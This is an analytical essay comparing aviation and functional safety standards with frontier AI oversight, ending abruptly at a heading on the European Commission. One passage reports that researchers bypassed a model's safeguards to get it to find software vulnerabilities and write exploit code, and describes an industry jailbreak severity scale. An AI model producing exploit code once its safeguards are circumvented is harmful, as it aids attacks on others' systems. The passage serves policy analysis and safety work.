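# Whether the conditions behind stringent avionics and functional safety standards exist for frontier AI

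## What the avionics and functional safety standards demand

DO-178C and IEC 61508 are technical standards for systems whose failure can kill people. DO-178C covers the software aboard civil aircraft. IEC 61508 covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. It applies to the electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep machinery, chemical plants and other hazardous equipment under control. Both are consensus standards, meaning that committees of the affected parties agreed on the text. They bind a firm only when a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. Compliance takes a great deal of work, and the firms that must comply helped write the requirements. What circumstances made such demanding consensus standards possible, and do they exist for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time,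 and the systems built on them)?

### DO-178C and the aircraft around it

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, published the first DO-178 in 1982. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study of the reasoning behind the standard, recounts that it was revised in 1985 and completely rewritten in 1992 as DO-178B. A joint committee of RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, then worked on DO-178C from March 2005 to November 2011, according to the study. EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. Regulators recognised DO-178C in 2013.

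Authorities approve airborne software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine, as Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011). The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is the authority's approval of the design, and is responsible for everything inside. In the United States, the binding rule on systems in large aeroplanes is a regulation, 14 CFR 25.1309. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives guidance on meeting that rule, but it has no legal force of its own and leaves applicants free to propose another method. DO-178C has a similar status. *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European authority, EASA, accepts it as a means of compliance, but an applicant who uses it should satisfy every objective for the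 relevant level.

Before considering any code, engineers list the functions of the aircraft and its systems and work out how each could fail. A function can stop, work incorrectly, or act when it shouldn't, and Rushby notes that simple loss is often the least serious of these. Engineers then assign each failure condition (a defined way a function can fail, with its effect on people) to one of five severity classes. Failure conditions with more severe effects must be rarer.

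| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Average probability per flight hour, on the order of |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ or less (one in a thousand) |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less (one in 100,000) |
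| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less (one in ten million) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less (one in a billion) |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough estimate British regulators made in the 1960s, when they were setting requirements for Concorde. By the FAA's account, they took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems, which gave one per ten million flight hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Because it was impractical to check the combined risk of every hazard against that total, they assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among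 them, which gave each a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA has kept the 10⁻⁹ figure because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. It treats such values as aids to engineering judgement, not as accident-rate goals. A calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. An older rule of fail-safe design also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, however unlikely a calculation makes it look, and much of the safety comes from this rule.

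Severity also determines the software's design assurance level (DAL). Software is Level A if its failure could lead to a catastrophic condition, B if hazardous, C if major, D if minor, and E if the software has no bearing on safety. For example, the failure of a system that detects and puts out fires in the cargo hold harms nobody unless a fire also breaks out. The FAA still wants any single failure that disables such a system, where it has no backup, to meet the criteria for a major failure condition, so its software is Level C unless the assessment finds something worse.

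The level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer must satisfy and how many of those require "independence", meaning that someone other than the person who did the work checks it.

| Software level | Worst failure condition it could lead to | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
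| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 |

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) gives the same totals for levels A to D. The independence figures come from a count by Rapita Systems, a vendor of verification tools, and deserve a little more caution. Older summaries often give 66, 65, 57 and 28, which are the totals for DO-178B.

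The biggest step in the table is between D and C. At Level D, the developer mostly has to show that the program meets its high-level requirements. From Level C upwards, reviews also cover the detailed requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, one of which requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a very strict measure of test thoroughness. Much of the extra stringency at Level A comes from requiring independent checks on more objectives, 33 instead of 21.

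An objective is a statement the developer must be able to support with evidence, for example that the source code complies with the detailed requirements. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's own engineers, lists the standard's ten tables of objectives. They cover planning; development; verification of the requirements, design and code; testing; a check on the verification itself; configuration management; quality assurance; and dealings with the certification authority. The developer breaks system requirements down into high-level software requirements, then into low-level ones, then into code, and reviewers check the output of each step against its input. Testers write tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code the tests exercised. The developer should be able to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test.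 The standard lets the developer choose the methods for meeting the objectives.

All of this assumes that the programmers were given the right requirements. When Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C, they found that it depended on a separate safety process and the system requirements that process produces. The standard supports the claim that software meets its specification, but the people who assessed the hazards are responsible for whether that specification is safe.

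### Why the software has no failure rate

The probabilities in the severity table apply to failure conditions of the aircraft's systems, and DO-178C assigns no failure rate to software at any level. Many summaries blur this distinction, which matters a lot to anyone who hopes to use the method for AI.

The reason is that both industries distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure happens when a physical part degrades, such as when a relay sticks or a sensor drifts. Nobody can predict the moment, but the rate is fairly stable across thousands of similar parts, so engineers can combine the parts' rates into a figure for the system. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design or code. Software does not wear out, but a faulty program fails every time the triggering circumstances arise. Every copy fails in the same way, so a backup computer running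 the same program is no help. How often the program fails depends on how often those circumstances arise, which is hard to know in advance for a fault that nobody has found. As a result, the industry has no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors, according to Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C*.

The industry has agreed on development assurance, which is planned work to find and remove mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The FAA recommends it for systems too complex to test exhaustively, with rigour in proportion to the severity of the possible effects. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) similarly defines the software level as establishing the rigour necessary to demonstrate compliance. An applicant can therefore calculate the probability of the hardware failures behind a catastrophic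 failure condition. That calculation includes no failure probability for the software, for which the applicant instead shows that the team met the Level A objectives.

The error usually comes from a table. Rapita Systems explains the matter clearly in its introduction, but it also publishes a summary of the levels with a column headed "Failure rate", which lists 10⁻⁹ beside Level A as though testers had measured Level A software against that figure. Levy and Perl (2026) are more careful in *Bounding the Black Box*, a proposal for statistical certification of AI systems, where they correctly attach 10⁻⁹ to a function such as flight control. But they do so straight after praising DO-178, and then treat the aviation method as proof that verifiable numerical thresholds are possible for highly complex systems. Aviation has a numerical target for the function and a body of evidence about the software's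 correctness, but a reader could easily conclude that it can measure software against one in a billion. Rushby calls it a conundrum why more evidence of correctness should make failures rarer.

### IEC 61508 and the safety integrity level

The International Electrotechnical Commission published the first parts of IEC 61508 in 1998 and a second edition in 2010. The standard is not specific to one product, and industries as different as oil refining and carmaking have derived their own standards from it. Its unit of analysis is the safety function, a specific action that controls a hazard, such as closing a valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high.

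The work here also begins with the hazard. Suppose that without protection, the pressure in a vessel would reach a dangerous level about once every ten years, and the operator and the regulator will tolerate one such event in 5,000 years. The protection has to cut the frequency by a factor of 500, so it may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002. That limit determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) the protective function must meet.

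| SIL | Functions called on rarely (once a year or less): average probability of failing on demand | Functions in frequent or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The pressure valve, at 0.002, is a SIL 2 function. The two columns exist because a protection system that sits idle for years fails differently from a controller that runs continuously. A fault in the idle system can stay hidden until an emergency, so the calculation for that system depends on how often maintenance staff test it.

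The designer then has to deal with random hardware failures and systematic failures separately. For random hardware failures, the designer takes failure rates for the sensor, the logic unit and the valve, adds the effect of testing and redundancy, and calculates whether the whole function stays inside its band. No such calculation is available for systematic failures, so IEC 61508 recommends development techniques instead. Tables in its annexes grade each technique at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or carrying no recommendation either way. Formal methods (specifying and checking a program mathematically) carry no recommendation at SIL 1, are recommended at SIL 2 and 3, and are highly recommended at SIL 4. Tests that execute every statement in the program are recommended at SIL 1 and highly recommended from SIL 2 upwards. A developer who leaves out a highly recommended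 technique has to record the reason and get the assessor to agree. The independence required of the assessor also rises with the SIL, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4.

This makes IEC 61508 more prescriptive about method than DO-178C. It also makes the confusion over failure rates more likely, because one label covers both a numerical band and a set of techniques. A supplier who advertises "SIL 3 software" means that the developers worked with the rigour SIL 3 requires. The failure-rate band applies to the complete safety function, from sensor to valve. *Software Safety Arguments*, a paper on how to argue that software is safe enough to use, also attributes the difficulty of proving a failure rate for software to the systematic nature of its failures.

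### Frontier AI and the conditions to check

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings that no person chose individually. In training, an algorithm adjusts these settings to improve the network's predictions on enormous quantities of text, code, images and other data. The developer then fine-tunes the model to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse some requests by training it further on selected examples, people's ratings of answers, and tasks where success earns a reward. The developer may offer the finished model to the public through an application, sell other firms access so that they can build products on it, or release the settings for anyone to run. Increasingly, those products are agents, which are models running in a loop with tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. An agent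 takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision. No specification describes everything the model should do, and the same model may be used to draft contracts and administer computer networks.

Whether anyone could write requirements of comparable severity for such models, and enforce them, depends on eight conditions.

- A public authority can refuse the product, and the maker cannot put it into service until the authority agrees.
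- Competent examiners, some of them acting on the authority's behalf, see enough of the maker's evidence to judge it.
- One integrator answers for the safety of the whole system, including the parts that came from suppliers.
- The system has a bounded function, so that engineers can list the ways it might fail and rank them by the harm they would do.
- Engineers have workable means of verifying the product against its requirements, whether by test, analysis or proof.
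- Evidence about how the developers worked gives good grounds for confidence where nobody can measure behaviour well enough.
- Investigators establish what went wrong in accidents and near misses, and the people who write the standards learn from their findings.
- A safety profession exists whose members share training and methods, and who have the standing to hold up a product.

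## Working out which conditions the standards needed

All eight conditions hold to some degree for airliners, but DO-178C may not have needed all of them. A condition was necessary if the standard could not have existed without it, and helpful if it only made the work easier or the result better. The difference matters for frontier AI because the lack of a necessary condition prevents a similar standard, while the lack of a helpful one only makes the effort harder.

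Two checks are enough to classify most of the conditions. If a sector has a demanding standard but lacks a condition, that condition was not necessary. If a condition appeared only after the standard, nobody needed it to write the standard, though they may have needed it later to make the standard stricter.

### Five sectors compared

For each sector, the table covers the systems that software controls or protects. Ratings such as "strong" and "patchy" are rough judgements, especially for medical devices and nuclear power.

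| Sector | Authority can refuse the product | Examiners | Who answers for the whole | Bounded function | Verification | Process evidence | Accident record | Safety profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes | Authority staff and delegated examiners | Aircraft manufacturer | Yes | Reviews and tests | Essential | Strong | Strong |
| Process plant | Seldom in advance; inspectors can step in later | Private certifiers, some state inspectors | Plant operator | Yes, and narrow | Failure rates for hardware, reviews and tests for software | Essential | Patchy | Grew alongside the standard |
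| US cars | No; recalls afterwards | Mostly the maker's staff or firms it hires | Carmaker | Mostly, though roads vary | Reviews, tests, simulation | Expected, but not by law | Large for crashes, thin for software | Fairly strong, newer |
| Medical devices | Yes, for riskier devices | Authority staff in the US, private bodies in Europe | Device maker | Yes, but devices differ widely | Reviews and tests, clinical trials for some | Essential | Many reports, uneven investigation | Mixed |
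| Nuclear power | Yes | The regulator's specialists | Licensed operator | Yes, and narrow | Reviews and heavy random testing | Essential | Few accidents, closely studied | Strong |

The column for bounded function has no outright "no" because engineers have to rank the consequences of a system's failure to set its safety level, and they can't do that until they know what the system is for. Quéré and Baufreton (2017), in *Normes pour la Sûreté de fonctionnement Logiciel et système*, presented work in which engineers from Airbus, Renault, Safran and other firms compared safety standards for aircraft, cars, process plant, nuclear power, railways and space. In every one of these domains, a system's safety level depends at least on the worst consequence of its failure.

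A function is easier to bound when it has a safe state, such as a closed valve or a shut-down reactor, because designers can put protection in a separate system that only has to reach that state. An airliner at cruising altitude has no such state. The aviation industry still wrote a demanding standard, so an easy safe state is helpful but not necessary.

Each sector also has someone responsible for the whole system. In a chemical plant, this is the operator, who may have bought the sensors, computers and valves from different companies.

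Verification and process evidence are harder to separate, because one can partly make up for weakness in the other. Rushby expresses the relationship as a product of two probabilities:

P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(it fails, if imperfect)

"Imperfect" here means that the software contains a fault that could cause a safety failure. According to Rushby, nuclear regulators assume that software is imperfect, so they set the first probability to 1 and typically want extensive random testing to show that the second is below one in 1,000. Aircraft certifiers assume that imperfect software will fail, so they set the second probability to 1 and rely entirely on good development work to make the first very small. This contrast is a simplification, since nuclear suppliers also follow development standards. Still, a sector with weak evidence from testing needs strong evidence from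 its development process, and vice versa, so the necessary condition seems to be enough evidence from the two combined.

Several of the advantages that Rushby credits to aviation made standards easier to establish but were not necessary. Few companies build aircraft systems, most have long experience, and airliners resemble one another, with major changes arriving in generations 10 or 20 years apart. He doubts that a uniform standard would suit medical devices as well, because they vary so much. Yet medical devices have their own international software standard, IEC 62304, and the car industry has a functional safety standard even though carmakers buy from a much larger and more varied set of suppliers than aircraft manufacturers do.

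### What took the place of a certifying authority

American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety rules, according to the Association for Advancing Automation's *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*. They usually keep the safety case (the structured argument that the system is safe enough) in-house, and face investigation or a recall if defects emerge. The industry nevertheless has ISO 26262, an automotive standard derived from IEC 61508. One reason, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Uncontrolled Rise of Functional Safety Standards*, is that carmakers and their suppliers want an agreed account of the state of the art to reduce their legal risk. A company in court can point to the standard it followed, and would have to justify ignoring it.

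This counterexample is weaker than it looks, because European governments require approval before a new type of car goes on sale, and many of the same companies sell in both Europe and the United States. American practice shows that firms will follow a demanding standard without an approving authority at home, but it doesn't show whether they would have written one if no such authority existed anywhere.

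IEC 61508 offers a better test because it spans industries that have no common regulator. In Britain, for example, workplace safety law requires employers to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable". The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a safety-critical system meets that requirement (Ladkin, 2008). Plant operators therefore have a reason to buy equipment that conforms to the standard, since they will have to defend their choices after an accident. To convince operators that their equipment conforms, suppliers pay private certifiers to assess it. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that suppliers were already offering products certified to IEC 61508. According to *Functional Safety Evolution*, a history by the certifier exida, the certificates covered the development process as well as the equipment.

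The IEC's overview of the standard (2022) lists similar pressures, including regulators who treat international standards as "accepted good practice" and companies that worry about their reputation for safety. Public authorities are still involved, but they mostly deal with the operator once the plant is running and seldom with the supplier beforehand.

European rules for consumer products combine several of these substitutes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how manufacturers test against agreed standards, declare compliance and accept legal responsibility, while accredited outside bodies review the riskier products. Retailers ask for the paperwork, and insurers use it to set prices. But Brundage and colleagues observe that full participation has often required a legal mandate. Commercial pressure can bring in most of an industry, but that is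 not enough if one reluctant company could do the worst of the damage.

Some of these standards therefore did not need a single authority that approves products in advance. In all five sectors, someone can impose a heavy loss on a maker with poor evidence, whether through a refused certificate, a recall, a lawsuit or a lost order. A recall or lawsuit works only if someone can trace the injury to the product and the damage is small enough for the company to repair or pay for. A lost order is a threat only when customers care about the risk, and they may not if it falls on other people.

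### Which came first

The aviation industry wrote the first version of its software standard, DO-178, in anticipation of the problem, before software had brought down an airliner. That version is usually dated to 1982, but RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* gives 1981, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) *Advisory Circular* that accepted it gives November 1981. Thirty years later, Rushby could still write that nobody had ascribed a crash in passenger service to software error (the 737 MAX crashes came later). In its circular, the FAA expected extensive use of microcomputers in future designs, so there had been little opportunity for such a crash by 1981.

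Software verification was not mature either. The first edition of DO-178 concentrated on documentation and testing, according to Rapita Systems. Researchers had formal methods, but Johnson notes in *Software Development* that DO-178B, the 1992 rewrite, admitted them only as an "alternative" and cited "inadequate maturity". The rewrite also added MC/DC, the strict coverage measure.

Weak verification may even have encouraged this type of standard. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), written when IEC 61508 was still a draft, says engineers relied on development procedures because there was no accepted failure rate for software.

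Aviation's standards built on earlier safety work. *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that for two decades after the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, American pilots flew without licences in aircraft that no official inspected. Federal regulation began in 1926. By 1981 the authorities had been refusing unsafe aircraft and studying crashes for half a century, manufacturers were responsible for the complete design, and engineers had the one-in-a-billion target and the rule of fail-safe design. Although there was no record of software disasters, the industry had a long record of aircraft disasters and people who knew how to investigate them.

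In functional safety, problems did come before the standard. During the 1980s, companies began to use computers for safety functions that relays and other simple hardware had performed. According to the ILO Encyclopaedia, the problems included poor planning, inadequate safety requirements, careless installation, documents that did not match the plant, and justified concern about whether the people involved were competent. *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bell, 1986) reports that the HSE began an extensive consultation in August 1984, hoping for agreement on three guidance documents. German and American bodies drafted their own documents. The IEC's members approved the first parts of the international standard in 1998, fourteen years after the HSE's consultation began.

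Accidents influenced the text as it was being written. The HSE studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical and petroleum plants and machinery, and the IEC overview lists their primary causes by stage.

| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Specification | 44% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
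| Changes after commissioning | 20% |

65% of the failures were already present before the system entered service, mostly because the specification was wrong. exida credits these studies with promoting the safety lifecycle, the idea that engineers must manage safety at every stage from the first concept to later modifications. IEC 61508 uses the lifecycle as its framework. A small sample of 34 incidents therefore influenced a standard that many industries now use.

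Some supposed preconditions, such as mature software verification and a specialist profession in functional safety, therefore seem to be at least partly products of the regime. In functional safety, a lack of competence was among the original complaints, and the certification market developed around the finished standard. A record of accidents caused by the new technology helped bring about IEC 61508, but DO-178 was developed without one. The conditions that pass both checks are a bounded function, someone accountable for the whole system, someone with the power to impose consequences for poor evidence, and enough combined evidence from testing and process. Every sector also has examiners of some kind, though they need not be public officials.

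Optimists about frontier AI can take encouragement from this, because it means a committee could start before the science of verification is ready. Skeptics can fairly reply that the first DO-178 could be much less demanding than its successors because it joined an older system of safeguards for a machine whose dangers engineers already understood. Those safeguards kept people alive while the missing pieces developed. I find nothing in the comparison that offers similar protection for a technology that arrives without such a system.

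### Aviation's wait for AI rules

Aviation also has a case where most of the conditions were present but a standard was still missing. Will Hunt examined the industry's adoption of AI in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* (Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, UC Berkeley, 2020) and presented his argument in a Fortune article the same year. His main example is NATS, Britain's air traffic control provider. Andy Taylor, a career controller at Heathrow, wanted computer vision to detect when an aircraft had cleared the runway, a repetitive task that distracts controllers from everything else. His biggest obstacle was the lack of AI safety regulations, which meant NATS had to build its safety argument from scratch.

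Hunt describes manufacturers such as Boeing and Airbus holding back on AI rather than rushing it into service before their rivals. They wanted the savings and safety benefits, but they expected new rules and were reluctant to invest heavily in a product that might not comply. Hunt warned that setting standards could take years or even decades without more resources for regulators and stronger political leadership.

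The most likely explanation is that the authority can refuse approval. A company gains nothing by being first with a system it cannot put into service. This supports the view that a strict regime can restrain a race, but it provides little evidence about how companies behave without one.

Hunt's technical explanation is that aircraft certification considers every possible input and output, while many AI models react unpredictably to slight changes in input. His claim about certification is too strong, since development assurance exists because engineers cannot test complex systems exhaustively. He is more convincing when he argues that regulators could not simply amend the old wording, because someone first had to research how to make AI behave predictably and how to measure its safety. An authority, accountable manufacturers and a strong safety culture were not enough to produce a standard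 without that research. The article describes the position in 2020, and committees have since worked on machine-learning supplements.

### How much the comparison can prove

The five rows are a small sample, and they are not independent. The IEC lists its process and nuclear standards as sector versions of IEC 61508, and the automotive standard comes from the same family. Once one industry had shown that safety levels and lifecycles were workable, others could adopt them without the conditions that first produced them. The five rows may have only two or three separate origins.

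All five are also cases where a demanding standard formed. There seems to be no systematic study of sectors where one did not. Ordinary business software would be an obvious candidate, since it has had decades of expensive failures and has no equivalent of DO-178C. If such sectors also had accountable suppliers and bounded functions, those conditions could still be necessary, but they would be much less useful for predicting where a standard will appear. Hindsight also makes the conditions harder to identify, because almost any lasting feature of a successful industry can look like a cause of its success.

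A condition that wasn't needed to write a standard may still be needed to make it work. The evidence on this is poor even in aviation. Rushby concludes that nobody knows exactly how well DO-178B works, or why, and suspects that company experience and close supervision by aircraft manufacturers contribute a good deal. He notes that manufacturers have outsourced much software development to companies without that experience, and now supervise their subcontractors less closely. This could be a natural experiment on which conditions matter, but the companies do not publish their data, and outsiders usually learn about a flaw only when it causes an incident.

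## Checking whether an authority can refuse a frontier model

Aviation authorities can penalise poor evidence by withholding the type certificate that every airliner design needs to enter service. Manufacturers follow DO-178C because of that requirement. They may use another method, but after spending billions on a new aircraft, they have little reason to take the risk.

### How an aircraft design gets its certificate

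In the United States, Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations sets out the procedure. EASA's is similar.

1. The manufacturer applies to the FAA with drawings and preliminary data. For a large airliner, the application stays valid for five years, and the manufacturer can ask for longer.
2. The FAA and the applicant settle the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. If the design has novel features that the rules did not foresee, the FAA writes and publishes special conditions for them.
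3. The applicant proposes a means of compliance for each rule, such as an analysis, a ground test or a flight test, and the FAA agrees or asks for something else. For software, the applicant submits an early plan that gives the level of each program and the evidence the developers will produce.
4. The applicant shows compliance, and the FAA makes findings. Its engineers, or examiners acting on its behalf, review reports, witness tests and fly the aircraft.
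5. The FAA issues the certificate if the design meets the certification basis and has no feature that makes it unsafe.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the work of continued airworthiness begins. The manufacturer must report serious failures, and the FAA can issue airworthiness directives, which are binding orders to inspect, repair or stop flying the aircraft. It can also suspend or revoke the certificate, subject to appeal.

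The Boeing 787 shows how this works for a new technology, even when the regulator misjudges it at first. The existing rules dealt with older kinds of battery, so the FAA wrote special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries in 2007 and certified the design in 2011. In January 2013, after batteries on two aircraft failed within days of each other, the FAA used its authority to ground the American 787 fleet until Boeing had redesigned the installation.

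The FAA and EASA also accept much of each other's work, under an agreement in force since 2011. The authority in the manufacturer's home territory leads, and the other focuses on differences in the rules and points of special concern before issuing its own certificate. This spares manufacturers a second full examination, but it requires the authorities to trust each other. After the two 737 MAX crashes, EASA did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

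### Four tests

An authority with comparable power over frontier AI would pass four tests.

- It can legally refuse a model before release, so that a developer who goes ahead without approval breaks the law.
- It has published its requirement in enough detail for a developer to predict the decision.
- It employs technical staff who can find fault with a developer's account of its own model.
- It can withdraw approval when new evidence emerges, and its order actually takes the model out of use.

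The table applies these tests to the main American and European arrangements as of December 2026. Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary testing in the United States. The American government used export control laws in June to force Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 out of service. The White House Accord is a set of promises by six companies, and the AI Act is the European Union's law on AI.

| Arrangement | Refusal before release | Published requirement | Technical staff | Withdrawal |
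|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certificate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | No, the benchmarks are classified | Security agencies | No |
| US export controls | Possibly, on doubtful legal grounds | No | Few with frontier AI experience | Used in June, on doubtful legal grounds |
| White House Accord | No | General promises | No monitoring plan announced | No |
| EU AI Act | No approval step | Yes, in general terms | Some, in the AI Office | Yes, within the EU |

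### Voluntary testing under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

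The order sets no consequence if the testers find something alarming, and it states that its section on frontier models authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It therefore fails the tests of refusal and withdrawal by design. The benchmarks fail the test of publication because they are classified. They also cover only cyber capabilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a pathogen.

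The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also notes that major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, or the review could be too short to find the risks. It adds that the order relies on existing budgets and leaves unclear what resources the agencies will have for benchmarking.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

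Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could remove a model anyway. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cyber defenders. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed the company to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled the models for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

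Commerce told Anthropic in a private letter that the company now needed an export licence. Such letters are fairly common for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The executive order's disclaimer did not prevent the letter, because it limits only what that section of the order authorises.

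The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by users from specified countries, then applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Commerce also had to treat access to the model as an export, although someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never receives the model's weights (its numerical settings) or source code. Commerce has traditionally classified cloud computing as a service outside these controls. Commerce's best reply is that a rival could collect enough answers to train a competing model, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national a compiled program as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds.

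The technical basis is also hard to assess, because most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in minimising the problem. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later said that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic said that several less capable models could do the same. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

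On 26 June, Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had been making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). An aircraft manufacturer in the same position would know which rule its design had broken and could propose how to show that it had fixed the problem.

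The episode supports both sides of the argument about transfer. Optimists can point out that the government took a commercial model offline within hours and that the developer complied even though it disagreed. The threat of another suspension also gave the industry a reason to write a standard. Anthropic noted that governments had no agreed basis for deciding when to act on a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards), and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. A consensus standard could start this way, although a scale for rating jailbreaks covers only a small part of what makes a model safe.

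Dean Ball, a former White House official who contributed to the administration's AI strategy, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary scheme was really an involuntary licensing regime, and that nobody, including the administration, knew how to get a licence. As evidence, he wrote that OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. He expected that, until a standard existed, the government would refuse any developer's request to release a comparable model to the public.

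That prediction was too strong, since Fable 5 returned on 1 July without a published standard. But his complaint about criteria still held, because the return did not show other developers what they would have to do to gain approval. Ball also noted that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A review lasting years, as in aviation, would therefore amount to a ban, so an authority would have to reach sound decisions in weeks.

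### The agency that would have to judge

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department, is the closest thing the United States has to a technical examiner of frontier models. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 CAISI had voluntary testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway objected that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight.

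The agency has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget (Associated Press, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, ABC News, 2026). In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in November the head of the parent institute was still filling in. The centre has stopped publishing its research. Ball adds that its staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the spring crisis over Mythos-class models, when the government most needed advice.

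In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Critics told the Associated Press that the agency might alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but the more serious problem for the third test is that outsiders have no way to judge the competence of an agency that has lost two directors in a year and publishes nothing.

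More money would not change the result of the first test. Britain's AI Security Institute is much better funded, but it too has no statutory power to block a model.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding".

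The accord might still affect how companies behave. A public promise gives employees, investors and journalists something to hold a company to, and an external auditor may find problems. But a company that breaks the promise can keep selling its model, and ABC News reported in November that the administration still had not said how it would monitor compliance.

### What the European Commission can do

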